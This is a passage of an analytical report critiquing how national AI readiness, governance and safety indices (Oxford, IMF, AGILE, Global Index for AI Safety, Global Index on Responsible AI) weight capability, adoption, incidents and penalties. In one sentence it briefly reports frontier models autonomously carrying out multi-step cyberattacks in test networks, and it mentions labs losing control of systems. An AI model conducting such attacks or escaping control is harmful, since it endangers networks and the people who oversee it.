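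The United Arab Emirates, in 19th place, scores 97 on public sector adoption but only 43 on resilience. Denmark, in 11th place, scores 85 on adoption and 90 on resilience. If each country's adoption score were capped at its resilience score, the Emirates' total would fall from 69.9 to 61.7, while Denmark's would stay at 74.7.

If the six pillars were weighted equally, the United States, France and the United Kingdom would keep the first three places, but Denmark would rise from 11th to 5th and China would fall from 8th to 12th. Denmark would gain because it is strong on resilience, which has a low weight in the index, and China would lose because it is strong on infrastructure and diffusion, which have high weights.

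Reversing the direction of public sector adoption has a larger effect. If its score enters as 100 minus its value, China moves ahead of the United States by 76.6 points to 75.5, and France drops from 2nd to 6th. This is the extreme case, in which adoption is entirely harmful. If part of its effect is harmful and the rest is useful, the United States stays ahead until the harmful share reaches about 92%.

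China gains from the reversal because it scores only 49 on public sector adoption, the lowest in the top 50. Iida and colleagues think China's overall position is too low, partly because outsiders have limited access to data on how its government uses AI. Missing data of this kind makes a secretive government look less advanced in a readiness index, but would make it look safer in a danger index that counted adoption as exposure.

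Data errors can also move countries many places. Oxford Insights published the 2025 ranking in December and replaced it in January 2026 because some scores were wrong. BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025) reported the original results, which put China 6th, South Korea 8th and Vietnam 57th. The corrected table has China 8th, South Korea 5th and Vietnam 45th. Many of the shifts caused by changing the index's weights are no larger than these.

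Comparisons with earlier years are also unreliable. The 2024 edition used 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*, and measured only how ready governments were to use AI in public services. China rose from 23rd to 8th between the two editions. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of China's strength, but in the same year they changed what the index measures, its indicators and its weights.

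### The IMF and the OECD

The IMF index covers 174 economies as of 2023 and has a simpler formula, which the fund sets out in IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*. After min-max scaling, the average of the indicators in each of four dimensions gives the dimension's score, and the index is the average of the four:

AIPI = (digital infrastructure + human capital and labour policies + innovation and economic integration + regulation and ethics) / 4

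Few of the indicators in the IMF's index are about AI. The rest include broadband subscriptions, postal reliability, years of schooling, bank credit and tariffs. The IMF argues that these conditions make it easier for a whole economy to adopt AI. It leaves out leadership in inventing AI so that it can compare rich and poor countries on the same terms.

Equal weights on the dimensions produce unequal weights on the indicators. Ten indicators share the digital infrastructure dimension, so each counts for 2.5% of the index. Regulation and ethics has two entries, one for how well the law adapts to digital business and one for the quality of government. If each entry counts as one indicator, each makes up 12.5% of the index, five times the weight of an infrastructure indicator such as the number of secure internet servers. The legal indicator comes from a survey of perceptions about whether the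 law can accommodate new business models, so a country could score well on it without any rules on dangerous AI.

The IMF also had to decide whether each indicator should raise or lower its score. It reversed the cost of internet access, so that cheaper access raises the score. It counted flexible wages as a strength because they help firms adopt new technology, but it added that centralised bargaining can also help, for instance by promoting retraining and protecting workers' rights. Flexible wages could therefore count for or against readiness, but the index treats them only as a strength, as the Oxford index does with adoption.

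As a check, the IMF recomputed the index with principal component analysis, which weights the indicators to capture as much of the variation between countries as possible, and got equivalent results. This supports using a simple average, but weights based on variation cannot show whether any indicator makes AI safer. The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries, because many indicators reflect opinions and nobody yet knows which institutions an economy needs to absorb AI.

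*Beyond the AI Divide*, a World Bank paper by Mandon (2025), suggests that the index largely measures long-run development. Mandon tested 67 historical, political and economic variables as predictors of a country's score. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the most reliable.

In February, the OECD (2026) published its own index, the OECD.AI Index, which is meant to measure national AI capabilities and track how far governments have carried out the organisation's recommendation on trustworthy AI. It uses 28 AI-specific indicators in five policy areas and covers OECD member countries. A single total would again leave readers unsure whether a country owed its rank to its capabilities or to its compliance with the recommendation.

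### What wider use does to risk

Wide use of AI creates the most exposure when many essential services rely on the same few systems, because one fault or successful attack can then affect all of those services at once. Staff may also lose the skills they need to work without the system. For catastrophic risk, this dependence matters more than the number of users. One system that controls an electricity grid may add far more to the danger than a million people drafting letters with a chatbot.

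IMF research on jobs shows how exposure and readiness can rise together. A job is exposed when AI can do many of its tasks, although AI may be more likely to assist the worker than to replace them. infoDOCKET's *New Research Tool* (2024) reports the IMF's estimate that AI could endanger 33% of jobs in advanced economies, 24% in emerging economies and 18% in low-income countries. It also reports that the IMF expects poorer countries to face fewer immediate disruptions, but that many of them lack the infrastructure and skilled workers to benefit from AI. The most prepared countries are therefore often the most exposed, and a preparedness score alone leaves out that exposure. Job losses are a different kind of harm from a catastrophe, but an index of catastrophic risk that relied on readiness scores would have the same gap.

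The argument that adoption protects a country starts from the fact that harm depends on the society as well as on the AI system. Gandhi and colleagues argue that tests of AI models have limited power to predict real-world risk, so they also assess how vulnerable and how resilient a country is. Ordinary users learn about AI's faults by using it, and a government that runs AI systems needs staff who understand them and who may notice new threats. A country that kept AI out altogether would still face attacks from abroad and would have fewer people able to respond.

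How much protection adoption brings depends on how organisations use AI, and recent surveys suggest that many have adopted it without the skills to use it well. In Latin America, around 80% of firms use AI tools, but only 23% report economic benefits and 6% a significant impact, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Will AI boost productivity or widen inequality?* Many of those firms lack the skills and governance to build AI into their main operations. Among public servants, 74% had used AI in the past year, but only 18% thought their government used it very effectively, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption*. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* finds that governments using AI have made gains in productivity and services, but that these gains depend on good data and a workforce able to oversee the systems.

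These figures are only indirect evidence of danger, but they suggest that people can be exposed to risk as soon as they start using a tool, while useful experience takes longer and depends on training and oversight. Adoption may therefore raise risk in the first years and lower it later if institutions catch up. A yearly index that always counts adoption as a strength, or always as a risk, would miss this change.

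Everyday use teaches people about frequent faults, such as invented facts or clumsy translations, because they see many examples and can correct them. Catastrophic failures are rare, and a thousand routine successes may make people less watchful. This is a good reason to give exposure more weight in an index of catastrophic risk than in an index of ordinary AI accidents. For the same reason, the share of essential services that could run without AI, or the share of reported incidents that led to a repair, may be a better indicator than the share of firms using AI.

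Sources disagree even on which countries have adopted AI. The survey that Zawya describes classes Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India as advanced adopters, and the United States, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Brazil as uneven ones. On the adoption pillar that Iida and colleagues score for Oxford Insights, Brazil gets 95 and the United States 93, ahead of Saudi Arabia at 89 and India at 79. The survey asked public servants about their work, whereas the pillar covers digital policy and how well a government delivers online services. A government can be very good at online services before its staff use much AI.

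### How far the indices agree

Indices that measure the same thing should have scores that rise and fall together. In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) correlated the scores of the Oxford, IMF and Tortoise indices, Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and the OECD's Going Digital, a broader measure of digital development. The average correlation between pairs of these five indices was 0.47. Adding the AGILE Index, which covers AI governance, and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which is based on human rights, lowered the average to 0.33.

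The indices fall into two clusters that the averages do not show. Oxford's index correlates with the IMF's at 0.93, and Tortoise's with Stanford's at 0.88. Correlations between the clusters are much weaker, such as 0.32 between the IMF's index and Stanford's. The 0.93 is consistent with Mandon's finding, since the older Oxford index and the IMF's both include infrastructure, education and the quality of government. Because of this overlap, high scores on both are not two independent confirmations that a country is ready for AI.

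Levy Yeyati also compared each country's best and worst rank across the seven indices. The gap is 61 places for India, 31 for China, 30 for Estonia, 12 for the United Kingdom and 4 for the United States. These gaps can mislead because the lists vary in length from 36 countries to more than 170, and dividing each rank by the length of its list changes the comparison. India, for example, ranks 4th in Stanford's tool and 65th in the IMF index, but 65th is still in the top 40% of the IMF list.

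| Country | Gap in places | Gap as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| India | 61 | 74 points |
| China | 31 | 23 points |
| Estonia | 30 | 86 points |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 31 points |
| United States | 4 | 11 points |

On this measure, Estonia has the widest gap, and the United Kingdom's is wider than China's. Estonia is near the top of the IMF index but 32nd out of 36 in Stanford's. This comparison also needs care, because Stanford's list contains mostly countries with a lot of AI activity, and 32nd among them may be a respectable position worldwide. Ranking only the countries that appear in all the indices would solve this problem.

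Levy Yeyati offers five explanations for the disagreement.

- The makers define AI readiness differently. Stanford emphasises research, Oxford government services and the IMF the ability to adapt.
- They measure what is easy to count, such as patents and published strategies, and miss informal innovation or documents in Spanish and Portuguese.
- They update at different times, and AI changes faster than the data.
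- They apply one framework to countries as different as Norway and Nigeria.
- Political assumptions enter the choice of indicators, and governments then "invest for the index".

Oxford's figures show how strong that last incentive can be. Switzerland ranks 26th and scores 39 on policy capacity, the pillar that covers AI policy, its funding and international cooperation. Full marks on that pillar would lift it to 14th with no change in its computing power, AI industry or use of AI. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a later version published by the Inter-American Development Bank, has the same range of correlations and proposes a scorecard that each Latin American country could adapt to its own priorities.

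Much of the disagreement is probably because the indices measure different things, even under the same label. Innovation and research scores from six of the indices correlate at 0.58 on average, but Stanford's research score and the IMF's innovation score correlate at only 0.02. The IMF's score includes tariffs and bank credit, which have little to do with publishing AI papers.

Levy Yeyati notes that the indices cover different countries and years, which alone can weaken a correlation. The study used an older Oxford edition, from before Iida and colleagues introduced the adoption pillar, so the 0.93 may not hold for the 2025 index. The Global Index on Responsible AI supposedly has little in common with the other indices overall, yet its governance scores correlate at almost 0.8 with those of both Oxford and the IMF. These results are hard to reconcile, so the fall to 0.33 is weaker evidence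 of a deep disagreement about governance.

### Adding a capability score to a governance score

Levy Yeyati's lowest reported correlation is −0.44, between Stanford's tool, which mostly measures capability, and the Global Index on Responsible AI. Countries with more AI activity tended to score worse on responsible AI. At most 36 countries appear in both, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to −0.13, and a few extreme scores, like that of the United States, could shift the correlation further. The correlation may also be negative because of which countries are included. Stanford's list leaves out most poor countries with little AI and weak governance, which would pull the correlation upwards.

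Suppose the figure is right and an index maker wants to combine the two scores. Let C be the capability z-score, G the governance z-score and r their correlation. The average of C and G has a variance of (1 + r) / 2. A danger index would reverse governance and average C with −G, which has a variance of (1 − r) / 2. The table compares r = −0.44 with r = 0.93, the correlation between the Oxford and IMF indices. Its last row shows how well a score weighted 60/40 matches one weighted 40/60.

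| | r = 0.93 | r = −0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the readiness average (standard deviation) | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Spread of the danger average (standard deviation) | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Correlation between the 60/40 and 40/60 readiness scores | 0.997 | 0.81 |

When capability and oversight are negatively correlated, adding them as strengths makes them cancel out. Countries' totals cluster in the middle, each component accounts for only 28% of the variation in the total, and a modest change of weights reorders the list. Averaging capability with weak oversight spreads the danger scores out, because countries that are high on one tend to be high on the other. When the correlation is strongly positive, at r = 0.93, the readiness average is very stable, but the danger average hardly varies, and the remaining variation may be mostly measurement error. An index maker who finds that capability and oversight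 almost always go together should therefore be wary of ranking countries by the difference between them.

Five countries from Levy Yeyati's data show this cancelling. The two right-hand columns average the published scores. Governance enters the first average as a strength and the second as 100 minus its score.

| Country | Stanford (capability) | Responsible AI (governance) | Readiness | Danger |
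|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75.5 | 72.8 | 74.1 | 51.3 |
| United Kingdom | 28.3 | 73.1 | 50.7 | 27.6 |
| Estonia | 9.5 | 67.6 | 38.6 | 20.9 |
| China | 35.3 | 35.3 | 35.3 | 50.0 |
| India | 27.4 | 38.5 | 33.0 | 44.5 |

Estonia and China are three points apart on readiness and 29 apart on danger. The readiness average gives nearly the same score to a country with little AI and strong governance as to one with far more AI and weak governance, although that difference matters most for risk. The danger column is only an illustration, because the governance score is about human rights more than catastrophic risk, and capability can also help with defence. Its ranking is also sensitive to the weights at the top, where the United States and China are almost tied for opposite reasons, and raising the weight of governance from 0.50 to 0.52 puts China first.

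## The AGILE Index and the Global Index for AI Safety: capability added to oversight

The last table combined one organisation's capability index with another's governance index, but some indices include both. One is the AGILE Index, which a team led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has published twice. The second edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), scores 40 countries on 43 indicators, grouped into 17 dimensions and four pillars.

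The team's guiding principle is that "the level of governance should match the level of development". Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2024) explained in the first edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024*, that too little governance lets AI harm society and too much stifles innovation.

### Four pillars with equal weights

According to the appendix to the 2025 edition, each pillar's score is the simple average of its dimension scores, and the index is the simple average of the four pillar scores, so each pillar has a weight of 25%.

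| Pillar | What raises the score | Dimensions | Weight of each dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development level | More research, computing power and private investment | 3 | 8.3% |
| AI governance environment | Fewer AI incidents and a better-run state | 2 | 12.5% |
| AI governance instruments | More AI strategies, laws, standards and public bodies | 7 | 3.6% |
| AI governance effectiveness | A public that understands and trusts AI, open models, research on governance | 5 | 5.0% |

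AI development therefore makes up a quarter of a country's score for AI governance. A country that builds more large AI systems scores higher even if its laws and regulators stay the same.

Zeng and colleagues include AI development in the AGILE Index on the grounds that governance needs it as a foundation. In the 2024 edition, they supported this with the strong correlation between a country's index score and its income per person. That evidence is partly circular, because rich countries tend to have more AI and the index gives points for having more AI. The same edition warns that new risks emerge as development rises, which would be a reason to treat the development pillar as a source of danger.

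Equal weights on the pillars again produce very unequal weights on the indicators. The number of AI incidents is the only indicator in its dimension, so it carries 12.5% of the index. Private investment in AI carries 4.2%, and the existence of a comprehensive national AI law carries 1.2%. (The team also rescales some dimension scores, which changes these figures somewhat.)

The effectiveness pillar also includes measures of adoption and capability, such as companies' willingness to adopt AI and the number of influential open models and datasets a country releases. China accounts for half of the influential open models from the 40 countries, which raises its score for governance effectiveness. A danger index might count open release against a country, because anyone can modify and redistribute an open model.

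The scale does not show how far ahead the leaders are. A country at the average gets 50, each standard deviation is worth 25 points, and the team cuts scores off at 0 and 100, so a country two standard deviations above the average scores the same as one six above it. When a few countries have far larger values than the rest, the team repeats the scaling in steps to spread out the smaller values. This makes comparisons among the other countries more informative, but a danger index would probably need to show the size of the lead at the top.

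The United States led China by 72.3 points to 68.5 in the 2024 edition, but China took first place in 2025. Zeng and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a more lenient American approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of a 2023 executive order on safe AI. The index's weights make it hard for one law to have that effect. If the American score for a comprehensive AI law had fallen from 100 to 0, the total would have dropped by 1.2 points, less than a third of the country's 2024 lead. The appendix also lists the United States as an example of a country with full marks on that indicator. The repeal may have lowered other indicators, but the team also added 26 countries and changed several indicators between the editions, which probably affected the scores too.

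### Why an average cannot measure a match

Zeng and colleagues publish the average score on each pillar for high-income countries and for all other countries. The last column shows how much each pillar adds to the difference between the two groups' totals.

| Pillar | High-income countries | Other countries | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development level | 48 | 24 | +6.00 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 | −0.25 |
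| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 | +5.00 |
| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 | −0.75 |
| **Average of the four** | **55** | **45** | **+10.00** |
| **Instruments minus development** | **+10** | **+14** | |

High-income countries lead by 10 points on the index, and 6 of those points come from having more AI. If the index measured how well a country's governance instruments keep up with its AI development, as the principle suggests, the other countries would be slightly ahead, with a margin of 14 points compared with 10 for high-income countries.

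An average can't express the principle, because AI growth brings a country with strong governance and little AI closer to a match between the two, but takes a country with little governance and a lot of AI further from one. The next table shows four invented countries that all score 40 on governance instruments.

| Development | Instruments | Average | Distance from a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
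| 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| 80 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The average ranks the worst-matched country first. Changing the weights would not help. With any positive weight on development, the score rises from the first row to the last, while the distance falls and then rises. Giving development a negative weight also fails, because the country with the least AI would then score best. The index maker has to compare the two pillars with each other before combining them with anything else.

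Subtracting one pillar from the other is also a problem because the two are scored differently. The development scores come mostly from quantities such as patents and data centres, measured against the other countries in the sample. The instrument scores come largely from yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an AI strategy. All 40 countries have one, so they all score 100 on that question. Nobody has established that a 50 on instruments is adequate for a 50 on development, so scoring 58 on instruments and 48 on development doesn't mean a country has ten points more governance than it needs. The differences of 10 and 14 show at most which group has more rules relative to its AI activity, and they are too close to each other to mean much.

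The team does apply its principle when it sorts the countries into four types. It calls Ireland, Israel and New Zealand "Governance Shortfallers" because their AI research and use are ahead of their rules. France, South Korea and Canada are "Governance Overachievers", with stronger rules than their level of AI research would suggest. The United States, China, Singapore and the United Kingdom score well on all four pillars, while countries such as India and South Africa are weak on most of them. The types give information that the total leaves out. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* likewise argues that the index is more valuable for showing gaps than for ranking countries.

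### A safety index with no capability pillar

Five months before the second AGILE Index, largely the same team released the *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which covers the same 40 countries but measures only safety. The United States leads with 76.0 points, followed by the United Kingdom (74.6), China (72.7) and South Korea (70.3). Scores drop quickly after that, and 28 countries have fewer than 30 points.

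The safety index has six pillars:

- the governance environment, which combines cybersecurity with AI incidents
- national AI safety institutions
- laws and technical frameworks
- safety research
- participation in international agreements and meetings
- planning against existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival

The method notes do not give the pillars' weights. None of the pillars measures capability directly, but countries with a large AI sector have an advantage on several of them. The United States and China each produced over 28% of the 40 countries' papers on AI safety. Singapore devoted the largest share of its AI papers to safety, 9.1%, but published fewer than a tenth as many safety papers as either country. Companies' safety commitments also count towards international participation, which favours countries that have AI companies.

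Some of the oversight indicators measure AI safety oversight only loosely. The team lists China's Cybersecurity Law and Saudi Arabia's Anti-Cyber Crime Law as AI safety laws, and acknowledges that laws written specifically for AI safety are still scarce. Argentina ranks 13th, ahead of Italy, India and Switzerland, although the team found that it had no relevant law or technical framework and took part in none of the ten international activities checked. The team counts Argentina's AI Unit for Security as a national AI safety institution, though the government announced it among new tools against cybercrime. If the six pillars have equal weights and the unit earned full marks for its pillar, it supplied 16.7 of Argentina's 27.9 points.

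### What a rising incident count means

Both indices deduct points for AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes harm such as injury, lost property or a breach of rights. The AGILE Index scores each country on its total number of incidents and on that number relative to the size of its economy, then subtracts the average of the two scores from 100. The reasoning is that a country with more incidents has a more urgent problem to govern.

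Nobody can count incidents directly, so the indices count records of them, which depend on both how many incidents happen and what share is noticed and reported. Suppose country A has 100 incidents and journalists report 60, while country B has 200 and journalists report 40. B looks safer than A although it has twice as many incidents. If B then passes a law requiring companies to report incidents, its records might rise to 120 and its score would fall, even though it has become no more dangerous.

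The AGILE Index has no separate indicator for incident reporting, so B would gain little or nothing to offset the loss. When a country's risk exposure score worsens by 8 points, its overall index score falls by 1 point. A government that cares about its rank therefore has a small reason to avoid learning about its own incidents, which is a bad incentive for a governance index to create.

The safety index takes its incident counts from an OECD monitor that collects media reports and sorts them automatically. The monitor recorded 366 incidents in 2022, 3,902 in 2023 and 7,979 in 2024. The *Global Index for AI Safety* presents this increase as a sign that the global safety environment is becoming more severe.

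Using later data from the same monitor, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) counts about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025. The earlier count for 2024 was almost three times as high, although its data ran only to October. Changes in how the monitor collects and groups reports probably explain most of the difference. The World Internet Conference cautions that such changes, gaps in coverage and reporting bias can all affect the totals, and that more records do not necessarily mean more incidents.

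Both series still show rapid growth, and some of it is surely real, since far more people used AI in 2025 than in 2022. Comparisons between countries are less reliable. The United States accounted for 31% of the recorded incidents in 2023 and 27% in 2024. In the first AGILE edition, the United States, China and the United Kingdom all scored lower on governance environment than on the index as a whole, and Zeng and colleagues concluded that the three face greater governance pressures than other countries. That may well be true, but all three also have large AI industries that attract a lot of press attention, and a count of media reports cannot distinguish greater governance pressure from greater press coverage.

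Incident counts are also a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Most records concern common harms, such as fraud with faked voices or false content, while the evidence about catastrophes comes mainly from tests of dangerous capabilities and from expert judgement. A country with thousands of recorded scams could have a lower chance of catastrophe than one with a handful of incidents and a laboratory that is about to lose control of a system.

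### How a poorly graded company can raise a country's safety score

Government planning counts for 60% of the existential safety pillar, and the *Global Index for AI Safety* found none in any of the 40 countries. The other 40% comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave six AI companies for their existential safety strategies. All differences between countries on this pillar therefore come from the company grades.

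| Country | Company | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | D+ |
| United States | OpenAI | D− |
| United States | xAI | F |
| United States | Meta | F |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | D |
| China | Zhipu AI | F |

The method notes don't include a rule for the 37 countries without a graded company, but the usual ways of filling the gap would all give them zero for the pillar. The result is zero if the missing grade counts as zero or if only the government part is used, because every government scored zero. The AGILE Index's method of replacing a missing indicator with the score of its dimension or pillar also gives zero. A country without a frontier developer would avoid the zero only if the team dropped the whole pillar for it or treated the absence of such a company as safe.

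Under any of the usual rules, hosting a frontier developer can raise a country's safety score but never lower it. An F counts the same as having no company, and a D counts for more. Suppose that the six pillars have equal weights and that a D is worth 1 on the four-point scale common in American schools. Google DeepMind's grade then adds 1.7 points to the United Kingdom's total, nearly all of its 1.9-point lead over China. The United States would gain 2.2 points if the team used the best American company's grade and 0.8 if it used the average of all four. The notes do not show which it used, and the difference of about 1.3 points is nearly as large as the American lead over the United Kingdom.

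A company that builds some of the world's most capable systems and gets a D for its plans to control them adds to the danger, compared with no company at all. A danger index would therefore count the company as a risk and use the grade to help decide how large a risk. Denmark, which has no graded company, ranks 37th in the safety index with 19.1 points, partly because it lacks the institutions and agreements that countries with frontier developers have more reason to create.

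### Capability as a danger and as a defence

Evidence that capability raises danger has grown since both indices came out. The World Internet Conference says AI makes it easier to write malicious code, impersonate people and find dangerous knowledge, and cites an April 2026 expert warning that AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. In test networks without active defences, frontier models have carried out multi-step cyberattacks on their own, although they could not complete a full attack against well-defended targets. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed cases in which their models affected real systems outside the test environments.

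Capability can also count as a strength. AI that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them. Countries with a strong AI sector are also more likely to have the specialist teams, tools and steady funding that safety research and adversarial testing depend on. Developers know more than anyone else about how they trained and tested their models, so a government that can call on them may understand the risks better.

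It is unclear how much expertise depends on having frontier companies. The United Kingdom had only one of the six graded companies, yet its AI Security Institute drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems for a December 2025 report. This suggests that access to models and skilled staff can be enough, although the institute may have benefited from the country's large AI research community. If access is enough, an index should credit the testing body itself, and there is less reason to count capability as a strength.

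The sign also depends on whose danger the index measures. A model built in the United States or China can harm people in Denmark, so an index of the danger a country *faces* might give little weight to its own capability and a lot to its defences. An index of the danger a country *creates* should give capability a large weight, because the harm can cross borders. Expertise and defensive tools first protect the country that has them, and protect others only if that country shares them. The AGILE Index and the safety index measure a country's own preparedness, and neither includes the risk that the country creates for others.

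If development is split as adoption was earlier, with a share *s* counted as danger, the average is 55 + *s* for high-income countries and 45 + 13*s* for the other countries. High-income countries stay ahead until *s* reaches about 0.83, largely because they also have stronger governance instruments. If development counted entirely as danger, the other countries would lead 58 to 56.

Individual countries would move much further than the groups. Development scores in the 2025 edition run from 9.2 to 94.2. If the pillar were completely reversed, the country with the highest Development score would lose 22 points overall and the country with the lowest would gain 20. Zeng and colleagues set the boundary of their highest tier at 60 points and the boundary of their lowest at 50, so a country could fall from the first tier to the third without any change in its AI systems or its laws.

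### An assessment without a total

In November 2026, Zeng and several members of the AGILE team took a different approach in their report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Zeng led the work with Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. They assessed how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators in six areas. They did not give countries scores, either overall or for each area, and warned readers against treating the results as a ranking.

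Countries are rated on each indicator in one of five tiers, from S (the highest) to D, based on several yes-or-no facts, 130 in all. The researchers set conditions for each tier and gave a country the highest tier whose conditions it met, rather than adding up the facts.

The indicator for laws and policies shows how tiers differ from an average. It has ten facts, and tier A requires at least one binding or proposed AI rule and at least one case in which a regulator investigated or acted against a specific AI product. A country could meet eight of the ten facts, with a comprehensive law, rules for general-purpose models and a national strategy, and still get only tier B because it has no enforcement case. Another country could reach tier A with a single regional rule and one investigation. An average would give the first country 80% and the second 20%. The tiers prevent laws and strategies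 from making up for missing enforcement, although the second country's A may be generous.

The researchers also changed how incidents count. To reach tier A for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and public records of incidents that the authorities received or handled. Handled incidents therefore count in a country's favour, while the two earlier indices count recorded incidents against it. Only about a quarter of the 24 countries reached tier S or A, tiers the researchers treat as a sign of relatively stable arrangements.

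Countries' readiness is uneven across the indicators linked to catastrophic risk. Nearly half of the countries have stable arrangements for safety research, and more than 40% have them for independent verification. Fewer than 40% have them for adversarial testing, and fewer than 30% for cross-border warnings and exercises. Only about a fifth have them for limits on deployment, which include the power to suspend or withdraw a system. Averaging the five figures would hide that limits on deployment are the least common.

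The Global Index for AI Safety has no separate area for capability, but capability still helps a country reach the top tier on some indicators. Tier S for transparency, for example, requires domestic organisations to publish reports on their AI, make safety commitments and disclose their progress. A country with no significant AI developers would struggle to meet those conditions, however good its regulators are. The index measures how much governance a country has. Because it leaves out capability, it cannot test the principle behind the AGILE Index, that governance should be sufficient for the AI a country builds and uses.

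The researchers used public documents up to the end of August 2026 and recorded "no" when they found no evidence, which disadvantages secretive governments, as in the Oxford index. They list the countries alphabetically within income groups and show each country's tier on each indicator. Counting a country's S and A tiers would turn the chart back into a ranking, with equal weights on all 22 indicators.

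## The Global Index on Responsible AI: a penalty for unacceptable uses by governments

The tiers in the World Internet Conference's assessment stop strong laws from making up for missing enforcement, but they don't give countries a total score. The Global Index on Responsible AI does, and it uses a penalty to try to limit how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Its makers score how well each country governs AI, then lower the score if the government itself uses AI in ways they consider unacceptable, such as mass facial recognition or social scoring.

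The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, released the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. This edition covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025. The average score is about 35 out of 100, and Norway ranks first with 75.3.

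### Three pillars and a multiplier

The method document, by Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), *Global Index on Responsible AI*, describes 38 indicators. Of these, 37 belong to three pillars:

- **AI policy** (weight 0.6) covers government frameworks, meaning laws, strategies and guidelines, and the initiatives that carry them out. It has 17 topics, from children's rights to public procurement.
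- **Civil society engagement** (0.1) covers the work of non-governmental organisations on AI and the channels through which governments let them take part.
- **Enabling conditions** (0.3) covers 15 measures from outside sources, including the rule of law, cybersecurity and the affordability of phones.

The indicators also fall under five themes with equal weight, such as "Trust and Safety" and "Labour and Skills". The last indicator counts the kinds of unacceptable-risk AI that the government uses, and it sets a multiplier:

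score = (0.6 × policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions) × multiplier

| Documented kinds of unacceptable-risk AI | Multiplier | Countries in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 2 |
| 4 or more | 0.90 | 2 |

The index penalised 35 countries. The split in the last column comes from comparing each country's published theme scores with its final score. China and the Netherlands received the full penalty, Israel and Belarus were penalised on three counts, and the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, India, Brazil, Greece and Ukraine were penalised on two.

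A hypothetical country that scores 60 on policy, 45 on civil society and 65 on enabling conditions has a raw score of 36 + 4.5 + 19.5 = 60. If its government uses four kinds of unacceptable-risk AI, the score falls to 54. The country can get back to 60 without giving up any of them by raising its policy score from 60 to 71.1, which brings its raw score to 66.7. Going from zero to full marks on children's rights adds 6.7 points to the policy score, and doing the same on public procurement adds another 6.7, so those two topics would more than offset the penalty.

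Adeleke and colleagues say in one place that the penalty stops strong performance elsewhere from offsetting such failures, and in another that it stops strong performance only from offsetting them fully. Only the second statement is accurate, because the penalty limits offsetting but does not prevent it. A ceiling would prevent it, for example a rule that no country with four kinds of unacceptable-risk AI can score above 50.

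Each additional kind of misuse also adds less to the penalty. The first takes 4% off the raw score, the next three take off 3%, 2% and 1%, and any further kinds take off nothing. Researchers record at most one case in each category, so a government with one facial-recognition network gets the same count as a government with fifty. The categories also count equally, so a discriminatory benefits system lowers the score as much as AI weapons in an armed conflict, although the two pose very different levels of catastrophic risk. The report *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* concedes that the penalty may miss the scale and severity of misuse and that a country engaged in serious violations may still score fairly well.

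Because the penalty multiplies the raw score, the same multiplier takes more points from countries with higher scores. The Netherlands and China have the same multiplier, but the Netherlands loses 7.7 points and China 4.8. Belarus loses 1.5 points for three kinds of misuse, and Myanmar loses 0.5 for one. An ordinary policy topic is worth 3 or 4 points of the raw score, so for the 60 countries with raw scores below 30, even the full penalty would subtract fewer points than a single topic is worth.

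This penalty is backwards for an index of danger because it takes the fewest points from countries with the weakest courts, regulators and press, where mass surveillance or autonomous weapons are probably most dangerous. To avoid this, the makers would need to apply the multiplier to a country's weaknesses instead of its strengths, or deduct a fixed number of points.

Still, the penalty is a sensible way to treat one part of adoption. In most of the indices covered so far, more adoption either always raises the score or always lowers it. This index gives no credit for using AI as such and penalizes specific government uses. The team therefore only had to decide which uses are clearly bad, not whether adoption in general is good or bad, and it took most of those uses from the EU AI Act's category of unacceptable risk.

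### How much the size of the penalty matters

Adeleke and colleagues apply the penalty at the end mainly so that it stays visible and the pillar scores stay easy to interpret. They do not derive the numbers 0.96 to 0.90 from anything, and it is hard to see how they could. The table below uses the published scores to give ranks with no penalty, with every reduction halved, with the published reductions, and with every reduction doubled (so that four kinds of misuse lower the score by 20%).

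| Country | Kinds of misuse | No penalty | Halved | Published | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| France | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| United States | 2 | 26 | 26 | 27 | 34 |
| China | 4 | 36 | 38 | 42 | 50 |

The Netherlands has the highest raw score in the index, 77.2, and France is also ahead of Norway before the penalty. Norway ranks first because the team found no unacceptable uses there. That seems fair, and half the penalty would still put Norway first, but the top of the ranking therefore depends on the part of the index with the weakest data.

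The United States loses four points but only one place in the ranking, because Colombia was the only country close enough behind to overtake it.

### Where researchers find misuse

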